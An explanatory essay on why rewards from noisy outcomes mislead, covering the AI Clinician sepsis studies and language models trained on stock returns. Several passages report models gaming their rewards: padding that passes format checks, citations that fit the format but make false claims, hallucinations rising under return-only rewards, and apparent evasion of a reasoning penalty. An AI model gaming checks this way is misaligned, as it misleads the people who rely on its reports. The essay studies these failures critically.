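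To avoid weights of exactly zero, the developers softened their policy so that it gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and divided the other 1% among the remaining doses. This lowers the score in the example only slightly, from 100 to 99.9, if the policy differs from the doctors' choice once in each fatal case and the doctors' doses were equally common in all ten cases.

Long stays make the problem worse because the weights from each period are multiplied together. If a policy and the doctors agreed in half of all periods, independently each time, only one patient in 16,384 would match for 14 periods in a row. In the test hospitals, patients received close to the recommended amount of fluid only about 36% of the time. Agreement is not independent from one period to the next, since a stable patient may need the same low dose all day, so stable patients may well receive most of the weight.

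On the second database, the method scored the doctors at 56.9 and the AI Clinician at 84.5. Because of the discount, a policy that saved every patient would score about 88 over 14 periods. If stays in the test hospitals were about that long, the doctors' score corresponds to about 18% of patients dying, close to the true figure of 16.4%, and the AI Clinician's score corresponds to about 2%. Changing the doses of two standard treatments is unlikely to prevent nearly nine in ten deaths from sepsis, so most of the estimated gain was probably an artefact.

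### Would no drugs at all be better?

The developers had also scored a policy of never giving either treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that this zero-drug policy outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They took this as a sign of a flaw in the model or the scoring. Their explanation was similar to the ten-patient example. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it is left out of the new policy's score if that policy would have acted differently.

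They also built their own version of the system and examined its advice for individual patients. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch, and the system advised no treatment. Yet its best policy had an estimated score of 40, about double the doctors' score.

However, the reconstruction differed from the original in important ways. Jeter and colleagues included only patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, to make sure that everyone in the data needed treatment. There were 5,366 of these patients, and 40% of them died. The reconstruction also used one-hour periods instead of four-hour ones, because vasopressors act almost at once.

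Komorowski and colleagues replied that a single patient's chart from a different model, trained on a small part of the data, is not evidence about their own model. The doctors in that case had themselves tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. They also objected to the choice of patients, because whether to start a treatment at all is one of the hardest decisions in medicine, and a system cannot learn to make it from patients who all received the treatment.

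They argued that the zero-drug policy's score was not comparable with the doctors', because importance sampling can evaluate that policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. If it did, they said, it would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

Their objections to the reconstruction are convincing, but their defence of the score is less so. They concede that the method can give a policy a high score because of which patients it is judged on. The AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors shows that it did not simply learn to withhold treatment, but its score could still be too high, since any policy scores better if it departs from the doctors' choices in fatal cases. Komorowski and colleagues also showed that their simulator predicted a death rate of 22.47%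 when it followed the doctors' policy, against a true rate of 22.5%. That is a good check on the simulator for the doses doctors usually gave, but it does not test the simulator's predictions for other doses.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) later addressed the criticism about low blood pressure more directly in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a study co-written by several of the original developers. They defined four kinds of dangerous decision, one of which was to give no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors did this in 54% of the 29,089 records in which mean arterial pressure was below 55, and the AI Clinician did it less often. Across all four kinds, the AI Clinician made 6% fewer dangerous decisions than doctors. When the team retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each one, the reduction grew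 to 12%. Some of the doctors' decisions may have been reasonable, since the patients whose low blood pressure they left untreated tended to be otherwise fairly well.

The same study gives another reason to distrust the scores. Off-policy evaluation put the original AI Clinician at 99.5 and the doctors at 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, these scores imply that one patient in 400 would die under the AI Clinician and that half died under the doctors. But in the Boston records, about one in five died.

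### Recoveries too good to be true

A single score for thousands of treatment decisions makes errors hard to find. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) looked at individual patients. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions, and picked out cases where the model recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They then compared the simulator's forecast for each patient with the medical notes.

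One woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors and were gently removing excess fluid. The rebuilt system recommended restarting both treatments, with 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours. The most common choice for patients in her state was 30 millilitres and no vasopressor. In two of five simulated futures, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most of them she left while still on the drug. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and then monitor her before discharging her from intensive care.

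Patients were in her state 632 times in the training data, and doctors chose the recommended dose only six times. Even if each of those six patients had a 10% risk of dying, the chance that all six would survive is more than half. The algorithm compares up to 25 doses in every state and keeps the one with the best record, so it tends to select rarely used doses whose few patients happened to survive. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The developers tried to prevent it by discarding moves that occurred fewer than five times, but that threshold is too low to rule out luck. Ji and colleagues suspect that small samples explain some of the high vasopressor doses. If so, the system's tendency to recommend vasopressors, which the developers cited in its defence, may be partly an error.

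Another patient arrived with signs of sepsis and pneumonia, turned out to have advanced lung cancer, and died of respiratory failure. The patient survived in all five simulated futures. Fluids and vasopressors don't treat cancer, so the policy was credited with a recovery that no dose of either could have produced.

Ji and colleagues found that the simulator was generally biased towards discharging patients alive, and that a shortcut in preparing the data, which other sepsis projects had also used, could distort its estimates. Researchers who looked only at the policy's average reward would miss both problems.

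### Effects before causes

Jeter and colleagues had also objected to the four-hour periods. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary may then show normal blood pressure and a large dose, and an adviser could learn to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data. The four-hour period has since become standard in sepsis research.

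Training records can give an adviser information that the doctor did not have when choosing a dose. If the adviser sees readings averaged over the period in which the doctor chose the dose, some of those readings come after the dose and reflect its effects. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, credit *Off by a beat*, a 2026 sepsis paper by Tang and colleagues, with showing how serious this risk is. The AI Clinician's database filed laboratory results under the time of the sample, so the system could use some results before doctors had them. Backtests of trading strategies have similar timing errors.

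The usual fix, pairing each dose with readings from the previous period, can also put events in the wrong order. For example, a patient's blood sugar might jump at 9:00, and a nurse might raise the insulin at 9:14. If one period runs from 8:00 to 12:00, the fix pairs the extra insulin with the normal readings from before 8:00. The jump then appears in the next set of readings, as if the insulin had caused it.

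Frost and colleagues looked for this reversal in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. They found more than 39,000 cases in which high blood sugar led to more insulin, typically within 14 minutes, and about 2,000 in which low blood sugar led to less. Dividing the records into fixed periods reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and longer periods reversed more.

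To measure the effect on advice, the team ran a trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A competent but imperfect artificial clinician treated the patients at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team then trained three kinds of adviser on the clinician's records. Two used reinforcement learning, and the third imitated the clinician. The team trained each kind on the original records and on versions with fixed time steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours.

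Both reinforcement learning advisers outperformed the artificial clinician when they trained on the original records. When the records were grouped into four-hour periods, every adviser did worse than the clinician it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than the same adviser trained on the original records. The reward measured how well the patient's blood sugar stayed in a safe range, so a lower reward would mean worse care.

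Off-policy evaluation failed to reveal the damage because the distorted records skewed the evaluation in the same way as the adviser. The team trained a second model on the records to predict the reward an adviser would earn, rather than using importance sampling. This model's predictions were fairly accurate on the original records. On the two-hour and four-hour records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those of the artificial clinician for advisers that actually matched the clinician or did worse.

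These results do not transfer directly to the AI Clinician, which uses a different type of learning and treats a different disease. The random timing of decisions is also unrealistic, because real doctors act faster when a patient gets worse. Still, 43 of the 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed used data in fixed time steps, so the problem could be widespread.

### Trials with patients

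A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, because researchers would choose at random which patients got the adviser's recommendations and then count real deaths. Frost and colleagues found that only three of their 50 studies had tested a system on patients prospectively. Those three concerned type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery, and none dealt with sepsis.

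Trials of any decision software in intensive care are rare. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials up to November 2025, with about 100,000 patients. Two reported fewer deaths, one using a model that predicts sepsis and the other an early-warning system. Such tools identify patients in danger, which is easier to learn from records than what dose would save them.

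The AI Clinician's developers have been moving towards a trial in stages. They first ran the system on batches of data from current UK patients and showed the results to off-duty doctors, so its advice could not affect anyone's care. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next stage, in which the system would run in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. This stage would involve an estimated 64 doctors and patients in total and would test whether the system is practical, in preparation for a large randomised trial. In 2026, eight years after the original paper, a copy of the registry entry listed the study as not yet enrolling.

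Researchers keep reporting large gains from old records. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) used a database from the same Boston hospital to estimate that its sepsis policy would reduce deaths by 78%. The OVISS study reported a more modest result, using reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Starting the drug earlier was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, told the magazine that the result supports earlier treatment but does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. A narrow finding like this is easy to test, since a trial can randomly assign patients to early or late vasopressin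 without using the adviser.

In practice, doctors would decide whether to follow the adviser, which could limit the harm from bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked a system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions to make. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following the advice would have been right only 31.8% of the time. With a less prescriptive form of advice, physicians chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Weak advice seems to have prompted the physicians to think again.

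That safeguard works best when doctors can recognise bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 study in a simulated intensive-care unit, points out that an adviser meant to outperform current care must sometimes recommend treatments that doctors would not have chosen. If the adviser gives no reasons, a doctor may be unable to tell a better treatment from a dangerous mistake.

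## Learning investment advice from noisy market returns

Past prices show what any small portfolio would have earned, so a training program can score each of an investment adviser's recommendations exactly, but the score is weak evidence of how good the advice was. If a drug company's shares jump 8% because a rival's trial fails, every adviser that picked them gets the same credit, whatever its reasons.

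### How long skill takes to show

The most common measure of investment performance is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Suppose an adviser's yearly returns above the risk-free rate have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over $T$ years. If each year's luck is independent, the standard error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

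$$t=\frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}}=\text{Sharpe ratio}\times\sqrt{T}$$

A common standard of evidence is a t of 2, which a portfolio with a true ratio of zero reaches by luck about 2% of the time. An adviser with a true ratio of 0.5 needs $(2/0.5)^2=16$ years before its t averages 2. Even then, about half of such advisers fall short, because bad luck is as likely as good luck. It takes about 32 years for four in five of them to pass. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) uses a stricter standard of 99.9% confidence and arrives at 43 years. Better advisers need less time, and their t averages 2 after four years if their true ratio is 1, or after one year if it is 2.

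Training rewards cover much shorter periods. If an adviser's excess returns have a yearly ratio of 0.5, the ratio for ten trading days is $0.5\times\sqrt{10/252}$, or about 0.1. This adviser beats the index in about 54% of ten-day periods, compared with 50% for an adviser with no skill.

Adding prompts does not help much if they share the same prices. Sun and colleagues paired each day of a year's Chinese market news with 15 investing styles, making roughly 3,600 prompts. But the prompts' ten-day windows overlap, and all 15 styles face the same market, so the rewards come from only about 24 separate stretches of prices. Comparing eight portfolios for the same prompt cancels out movements of the whole market but not a good year for one industry, so training will repeatedly reward portfolios that favor that industry.

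### The best of many worthless strategies

The 16-year figure applies to a strategy that someone chose before looking at its record. Developers usually try many strategies and keep the best, and a researcher at an investment firm pitches only strategies that meet the firm's threshold.

By the formula above, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The best of $N$ such strategies will have a positive ratio by luck alone. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado gave an approximation for its expected size in 2014:

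$$E[\text{best ratio}]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)\right]$$

$z(p)$ is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability $p$, $\gamma$ is about 0.577 and $e$ is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, the two values of $z$ are 2.33 and 2.68, so the expression in brackets is about 2.53.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best ratio over four months | Over one year | Over five years | Over 16 years |
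| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.73 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 4.38 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 5.64 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.81 |

A developer who tests 100 worthless strategies on five years of prices should expect the best one to show a ratio of 1.13, more than twice that of the skilled adviser above. This effect, called backtest overfitting, comes from selecting on luck, as does the regression in noisy scores, but here the best strategy's expected luck grows with the number tested. The calculation of 1.13 assumes that the strategies are independent. Variations on a single idea tend to win and lose together, which makes the best one less extreme. If every pair has a correlation of 0.75, the figures in the table halve.

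*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out that the strategy with the highest measured Sharpe ratio may not have the highest true one. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) describes a standard correction, which calculates the chance that one worthless strategy would do as well as the winner, uses it to find the chance that the best of $N$ would, and converts that back into a Sharpe ratio. After 100 independent trials on ten years of data, the correction reduces a measured ratio of 1 to 0.46, but a ratio of 1.5 only to 1.17. According to *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022), a large ratio needs a smaller reduction because it is more likely to reflect a real profit.

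The correction requires $N$, which is hard to count in reinforcement learning because the training program changes the policy after every batch of attempts, and developers also choose among models, reward formulas and stopping points. A reader who sees only the final backtest cannot tell how large the search was.

### Trained on Chinese returns, tested in two markets

Sun and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when these returns become the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on the ten-day excess returns of its Chinese portfolios, less trading costs of 0.15% each way. They then tested it on Chinese shares from July to October 2025 and, without further training, on US shares over the same months. The figures are averages over five runs with different random seeds, and the hallucination rate tracks invented content in the model's reasoning:

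| | China: return | China: Sharpe ratio | China: hallucination rate | US: return | US: Sharpe ratio | US: hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market index | 17.91% | 3.31 | – | 10.43% | 2.42 | – |
| Untrained model | 32.60% | 2.79 | 0.019 | 16.90% | 2.18 | 0.069 |
| Rewarded for returns only | 37.62% | 3.03 | 0.225 | 12.63% | 1.71 | 0.141 |
| Returns plus a fixed bonus for reasoning | 39.38% | 3.07 | 0.004 | 11.40% | 1.47 | 0.092 |
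| Returns scaled by reasoning | 37.76% | 3.04 | 0.001 | 15.34% | 1.95 | 0.080 |

Training on returns alone raised the model's returns in China, but it also raised the hallucination rate there about twelvefold, and in the US the trained model earned less than the untrained one. The increase in hallucinations and the weaker US returns both fit the team's diagnosis that the model had memorised past winners. The Chinese test began the day after the training year ended, so a model that kept buying the same winners would have profited for as long as the trend lasted, but knowing those stocks was no use in the US.

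### Paying for returns only when the reasoning holds up

To discourage this, Sun and colleagues added a score $s$, from 0 to 1, for the quality of the reasoning. A search program finds news passages that mention the chosen shares. A second language model, the judge, rates whether those passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the passages. The score is the average of the three ratings. When the judge had to read the full text instead of the selected passages, the trained model's return in the Chinese market fell from 37.76% to 26.45%.

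One version of the reward adds a fixed bonus of $2s$ to the return $r$. The version the team prefers uses the score to scale the return:

$$G=\begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r>0\\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r\le 0\end{cases}$$

With perfect reasoning, a 4% gain receives a reward of 6 and a 4% loss receives −4. With worthless reasoning, the rewards are 2 and −8.

The two halves of the formula differ because a symmetric gate, $G=rs$, can reward bad reasoning. Under that gate, a 4% loss gives a reward of −4 if the reasoning is perfect and 0 if it is worthless. Better reasoning changes the average reward in proportion to the expected return $E[r]$, so when the expected return is negative, the model gets a higher average reward for worse reasoning. Under the asymmetric gate, the gain from better reasoning is proportional to $E|r|$, which is never negative.

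Sun and colleagues trained a model with the symmetric gate, and its reasoning scored 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. They call this penalty evasion. With the asymmetric gate, the score on losing trades was 0.966. Evasion is a plausible explanation, but the model writes its reasoning before the return arrives, so it can evade the penalty only when it has some hint that a trade will lose. Weak reasoning may also have led to worse trades, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

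The asymmetric gate also gives a model that reasons well more reward for choosing volatile shares. At a reasoning score of 0.97, it multiplies gains by 1.47 and losses by only 1.03, so a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 10% has an average return of zero but an average reward of 2.2 points. In the Chinese test, the largest fall in the portfolio's value was 12.0% for the version trained with this gate and 9.8% for the untrained model. However, it was also 12.0% for the fixed-bonus version, so the gate may not be the cause.

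### Can a judge recognise luck?

The argument for the preferred reward is that it reduces variance. Sun and colleagues write the return as $r=r^*+\xi$, where $r^*$ is the part that the reasoning justifies and $\xi$ is luck. They assume that when a trade profits through luck alone, the reasoning score is close to zero. The gate then multiplies the return by 0.5, which cuts the variance of the reward to a quarter and keeps luck from dominating training.

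But the judge compares the reasoning with the news and has no information about why the price moved. A sensible argument for buying a share gets a high score even if the share then rises for an unrelated reason, and multiplying gains by 1.5 makes their variance 2.25 times as large. By the end of training, the average reasoning score in the Chinese test was 0.974, so the gate was amplifying nearly every gain, including those due to luck. The gate also does little to separate good reasoning from bad if all eight answers to a prompt have similar scores, because training compares the answers only with one another.

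The gate can still discourage invented facts, and the fall in the hallucination rate suggests that it did. It is less clear whether the gate leads to sound investment reasoning. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the model was instructed to find distressed companies with new management and falling debt, and was allowed to report no opportunity. The day's news identified no such companies. The model's output states this several times, but still recommends five companies with good results or forecasts, on the theory that restructuring might explain them.

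The returns are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Over four months, a Sharpe ratio of 3 corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 1.7. Comparisons between the models are less noisy because they all traded in the same market, but one unusual season can still favour one style of picking shares. In China, the index had a higher Sharpe ratio than every model, including larger models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the US, its Sharpe ratio was higher than that of every version of Qwen. The models earned more than the index in both markets, but most of them took more risk for each point of return.

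US returns also varied widely across the five runs. The preferred version earned 15.34% with a standard deviation of 4.29 points, and the returns-only version earned 12.63% with a standard deviation of 1.23 points. The gap is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to establish that the gate helped. Even with the gate, the trained model earned less than the untrained one. The standard deviations reflect only the randomness of training and sampling, because all five runs covered the same four months.

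The rise in hallucinations is a more reliable result because it does not depend on which shares happened to go up. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed step to save computing costs, so they did not test whether longer training would teach the model to fool the judge.

### Grading calls instead of paying returns

*Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, dealt with the noise by changing what counts as a right answer. Its 4-billion-parameter model covers 12 large US companies and two index funds. For each share and day, the researchers take the returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, divide each by its recent volatility, and combine them with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. They then rank the results and label the top 15% "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the bottom 3% "strong sell".

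The model writes an analysis and chooses one of the five labels. An exact match scores 1, the right direction with the wrong strength scores 0.75, and the worst mistakes score below −2. Because the reward depends on the label, a gain of 300% counts no more than any other result in the top 15%. This avoids the heavy tails that come with rewarding raw returns. Dividing by volatility also stops the most volatile shares from dominating the labels. But each label still comes from a single stretch of prices, so most of the luck remains.

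The labels also favour optimism. A model that ignored the news would average −0.06 under the printed reward table if it always answered "buy" and −0.92 if it always answered "sell". The team says it penalises false optimism more heavily than false pessimism, but the printed table does the opposite in the most extreme cases, with a penalty of 2.25 for answering "strong sell" when the label is "strong buy" and 2.00 for the reverse. The text also describes labels based on future returns, but the printed labelling procedure compares each day's price with earlier ones. If the team ran that procedure as printed, the model learned to recognise recent trends rather than predict future returns.

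The paper's most useful evidence comes from a failed first attempt, in which Xiao and colleagues combined the market reward with detailed rewards for format, such as the number and length of sections. The model learned to produce short, repetitive text and padding that passed the checks. Some outputs had perfect headings and balanced sections but nonsensical or missing analysis. The team then split the training into stages, first for structure, then for evidence and finally for the market call.

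The evidence stage rewards the model for supporting each claim with a quotation and a source, but the formula checks only for text in the right format. A sample analysis of Microsoft cites a "golden cross", a bullish sign in which the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average. But the same sentence gives the 50-day average as \$388.54 and the 200-day average as \$411.72, so the claim is false even though it has the required quotation and source. The judge in Sun and colleagues' design at least compares the reasoning with the news.

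In a backtest from June to August 2024, the finished model had a Sharpe ratio of 1.80 on Apple, compared with 1.24 for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For Nvidia, the paper gives the ratio as 2.72 in one place and 1.88 in another. Three months are too short to show much, since luck alone gives a ratio measured over that period a standard deviation of about 2. The test period also falls in the middle of the data, which runs from January 2024 to May 2025. The team excluded those three months from training but used later ones, so the model may have learned from later news and prices how the stocks performed that summer.

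### Models that remember the prices

Language models may have memorized past prices before any financial training begins. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that GPT-4o could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates before its training data ended in October 2023. It could also recall some individual share prices, especially for well-known companies. If such a model is trained on returns from a period already covered by its training data, it can earn reward by recalling which shares rose, and the reward would then strengthen this recall, which doesn't help predict future prices.

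Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training does not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. Its answers were right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, they were right 40% of the time.

Hiding names and dates is not reliable either. The researchers removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. They also proved that if a model has seen the outcomes, no one can tell from its forecasts how well it would have done without them. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a model that has memorized the outcome could still give a wrong forecast by imitating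 someone who doesn't know it.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) describes a test for the problem. The model gets only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and has to say whether the shares went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". Because the prompt contains no news, any confident answer must come from the model's training. For 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares roughly quadrupled after news of a government loan, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

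Gao and colleagues then checked whether this kind of memory made the model look better at interpreting news. In the years its training data covered, a headline that the model rated one step more favourably was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When the model's recall was one standard deviation stronger, that difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. This increase disappeared in 2024, after the training data ended.

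Memory of later events probably explains only part of why models do well in backtests. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before each test period with versions that had also seen later text. The later text raised one model's Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 and another's from 0.86 to 1.46, while a third model showed no such pattern. Without it, the first model kept most of its apparent performance, but the second model's ratio was about 40% lower.

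Backtests also inflate returns when they include only companies that are still successful today, because they leave out the failures an investor might have bought at the time. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that much of the excess return from language models vanished after the developers of FINSABER, a testing framework, corrected for this survivorship bias and for knowledge of the future.

### Forecasts made before the outcome

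Recording a forecast before the event avoids the memory problem. In *ChatMacro*, a Federal Reserve study, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. When they instead prompted the model to simulate forecasts for past dates, its accuracy was comparable to that of existing benchmarks.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most careful tests on share prices in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*. They studied models that read company news and estimate the probabilities of different share price moves. Their main model, Laya-Fin, was trained on news and actual five-day price moves between July 2024 and June 2025. The training signal was the market outcome, although they did not use reinforcement learning. They fixed their hypotheses and trading rules in advance and held back the prices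 for January to July 2026, which they examined only once.

For each day, the team measured the rank correlation between the model's readings and share price moves. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, but even a small positive one can be profitable across hundreds of shares. Laya-Fin scored 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters, which many papers would have reported as a success. On the sealed data it scored 0.020, with a t-statistic of 1.7. That is compatible with a small real signal, but not one as strong as the validation scores suggested. Selection would produce part of this drop, because the team had chosen Laya-Fin for its high score in the second validation quarter.

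None of the team's preregistered trading strategies made a convincing profit after costs. The strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio before costs, 1.88, needed trading costs below 0.083% per trade to break even. The team also logged its trials, so we can apply Bailey and López de Prado's formula. For 545 trials and 140 trading days, the expected best Sharpe ratio among worthless strategies is 0.26 daily, or about 4.1 annualized.

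Dehkordi and colleagues then looked for conditions where the signal might be stronger, such as certain kinds of news. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, eight passed a strict test on both validation quarters, and trading strategies based on them reached Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. On the 2026 data, five of the eight changed sign, and every strategy lost money after costs.

The study also tested three commercial models and found that a correct reading of the news may earn nothing, because the market has already reacted by the time an investor can buy at the opening price. The models' readings had a correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with price moves between the previous close and the market's opening, but about zero with moves after the opening. The models read the news at 9:15, 15 minutes before trading opened, when part of the overnight move had already happened.

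The commercial models could have benefited from memory of the test period, since their developers released them after it ended. They identified the company behind anonymised news in 66% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for guesses based on how much news each company had. But showing one of them the real names hardly changed its results. An open model that rarely recognised the companies also had a signal for overnight returns but none for returns after the market opened.

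The readings contained some real information. On days when companies were due to report earnings, Laya-Fin's correlation stayed between 0.106 and 0.134 in all three periods. The team found this only after opening the sealed data, so it needs a new test. Results from one of the commercial models showed that the market had mostly priced in the earnings news, too, by the time it opened.

This was still a simulation, with no real orders. The team did not model the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them, which live trading would add. In October 2026 they registered a further test on news published after the release of every model in the study, but they had not run it when they published in November.

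## Profits from hidden risk, manipulation and collusion

Rewarding an AI investment adviser for profit can also reward it for making money in ways its client or the public would reject. The adviser may expose the client to a risk that has not yet shown up in the returns, mislead other traders, or quietly collude with them.

### Rare losses

Suppose a strategy gains 0.5% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60% in the other. On average it loses about 0.1% a month, and an investor who holds it through 99 good months and one bad one ends up with about 66% of the starting money. But the chance of a three-year record with no losses is $0.99^{36}$, or about 70%. Sun and colleagues trained their adviser on one year of data, and the chance of a year with no losses is 89%. Training on such a year would make an adviser more likely to choose the strategy, since every trade in it earned a reward.

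More data improves estimates of a rare event's probability only slowly. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, considers estimating an event's yearly probability $p$ by counting the years in which it occurs. After $T$ years, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. If $p$ is 5%, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 475 years.

Strategies like this are easy to build because they amount to selling insurance. A put option pays its owner if a share or an index falls below a set level, so the seller collects a premium in ordinary months and pays out in a crash. Lo invented a hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that only sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each put would pay out if the index fell more than about 7% below its level at the time of sale. Lo calculated what the fund would have earned at real market prices from 1992 to 1999.

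| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund made no forecasts. Its record includes the market turmoil after Russia's default in 1998, when the fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September. It still finished that year up 87.3%, which would have reassured a client who treated 1998 as a test of how the fund would do in a bad year.

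Forbidding options would not remove the danger. Lo describes a second hypothetical fund that reproduces the payoff of selling puts using only ordinary shares and cash. Its weekly holdings of any one stock would show only that it bought more when the price fell and sold some when it rose, which looks sensible. An AI adviser that only picks shares could therefore learn to take this risk too.

Spreading money across several such funds may not help either. In Lo's model, two funds have unrelated returns in normal times, but a shock hits both with a probability of 0.001. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's ordinary returns, the correlation between the funds is 0.0099 overall but about 0.91 during the shock.

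### Raising the Sharpe ratio without skill

The Sharpe ratio divides returns by their standard deviation, so it treats an unusually large gain as risk. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of an imaginary analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will do better than the others over the coming year. The analyst never has a losing year and typically earns about 64% a year, yet the Sharpe ratio for utility companies is only about 2.5.

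A manager can therefore improve the ratio by selling off the best outcomes. In an invented example, an investment's return above the risk-free rate is equally likely to be 30%, 10% or −10%. The average is 10%, the standard deviation is 16.3% and the Sharpe ratio is 0.61. The manager then sells all gains above 10% to someone else for 3% up front, so the outcomes become 13%, 13% and −7%. The client now earns less on average, 6.3%, but the standard deviation falls proportionally more, to 9.4%. The ratio rises to 0.67, although the manager has predicted nothing.

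Goetzmann and colleagues derived the highest ratio that anyone can reach this way:

$$S_{\max}=\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i}-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the true probability of outcome $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that market prices imply. Investors pay extra for protection against bad outcomes, so $q_i$ is higher than $p_i$ for a crash and lower for a boom. In the example, implied probabilities of 15%, 20% and 65% make 3% a fair price for the top gains, and the highest possible ratio is 0.674. The strategy that reaches this maximum has its lowest returns where $q_i/p_i$ is highest, which means it sells the most insurance against the outcomes that investors fear most.

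In their model of a stock index with a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, selling the gains above a certain level raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling puts as well raises it to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748. Once the index has fallen 12%, that portfolio loses 3.58 points for every further point the index falls.

These modest increases are in the true ratio, which accounts for crashes. A short record without a crash can show a much higher ratio. In the hypothetical strategy that gains 0.5% almost every month, a record with no losses has no variation, so its measured ratio is infinite.

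Investors have lost money on records like this. In 1998 Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account that Goetzmann and colleagues quote, its manager said the fund could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose only if certain stocks fell more than 30%. The fund appears to have been selling puts. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

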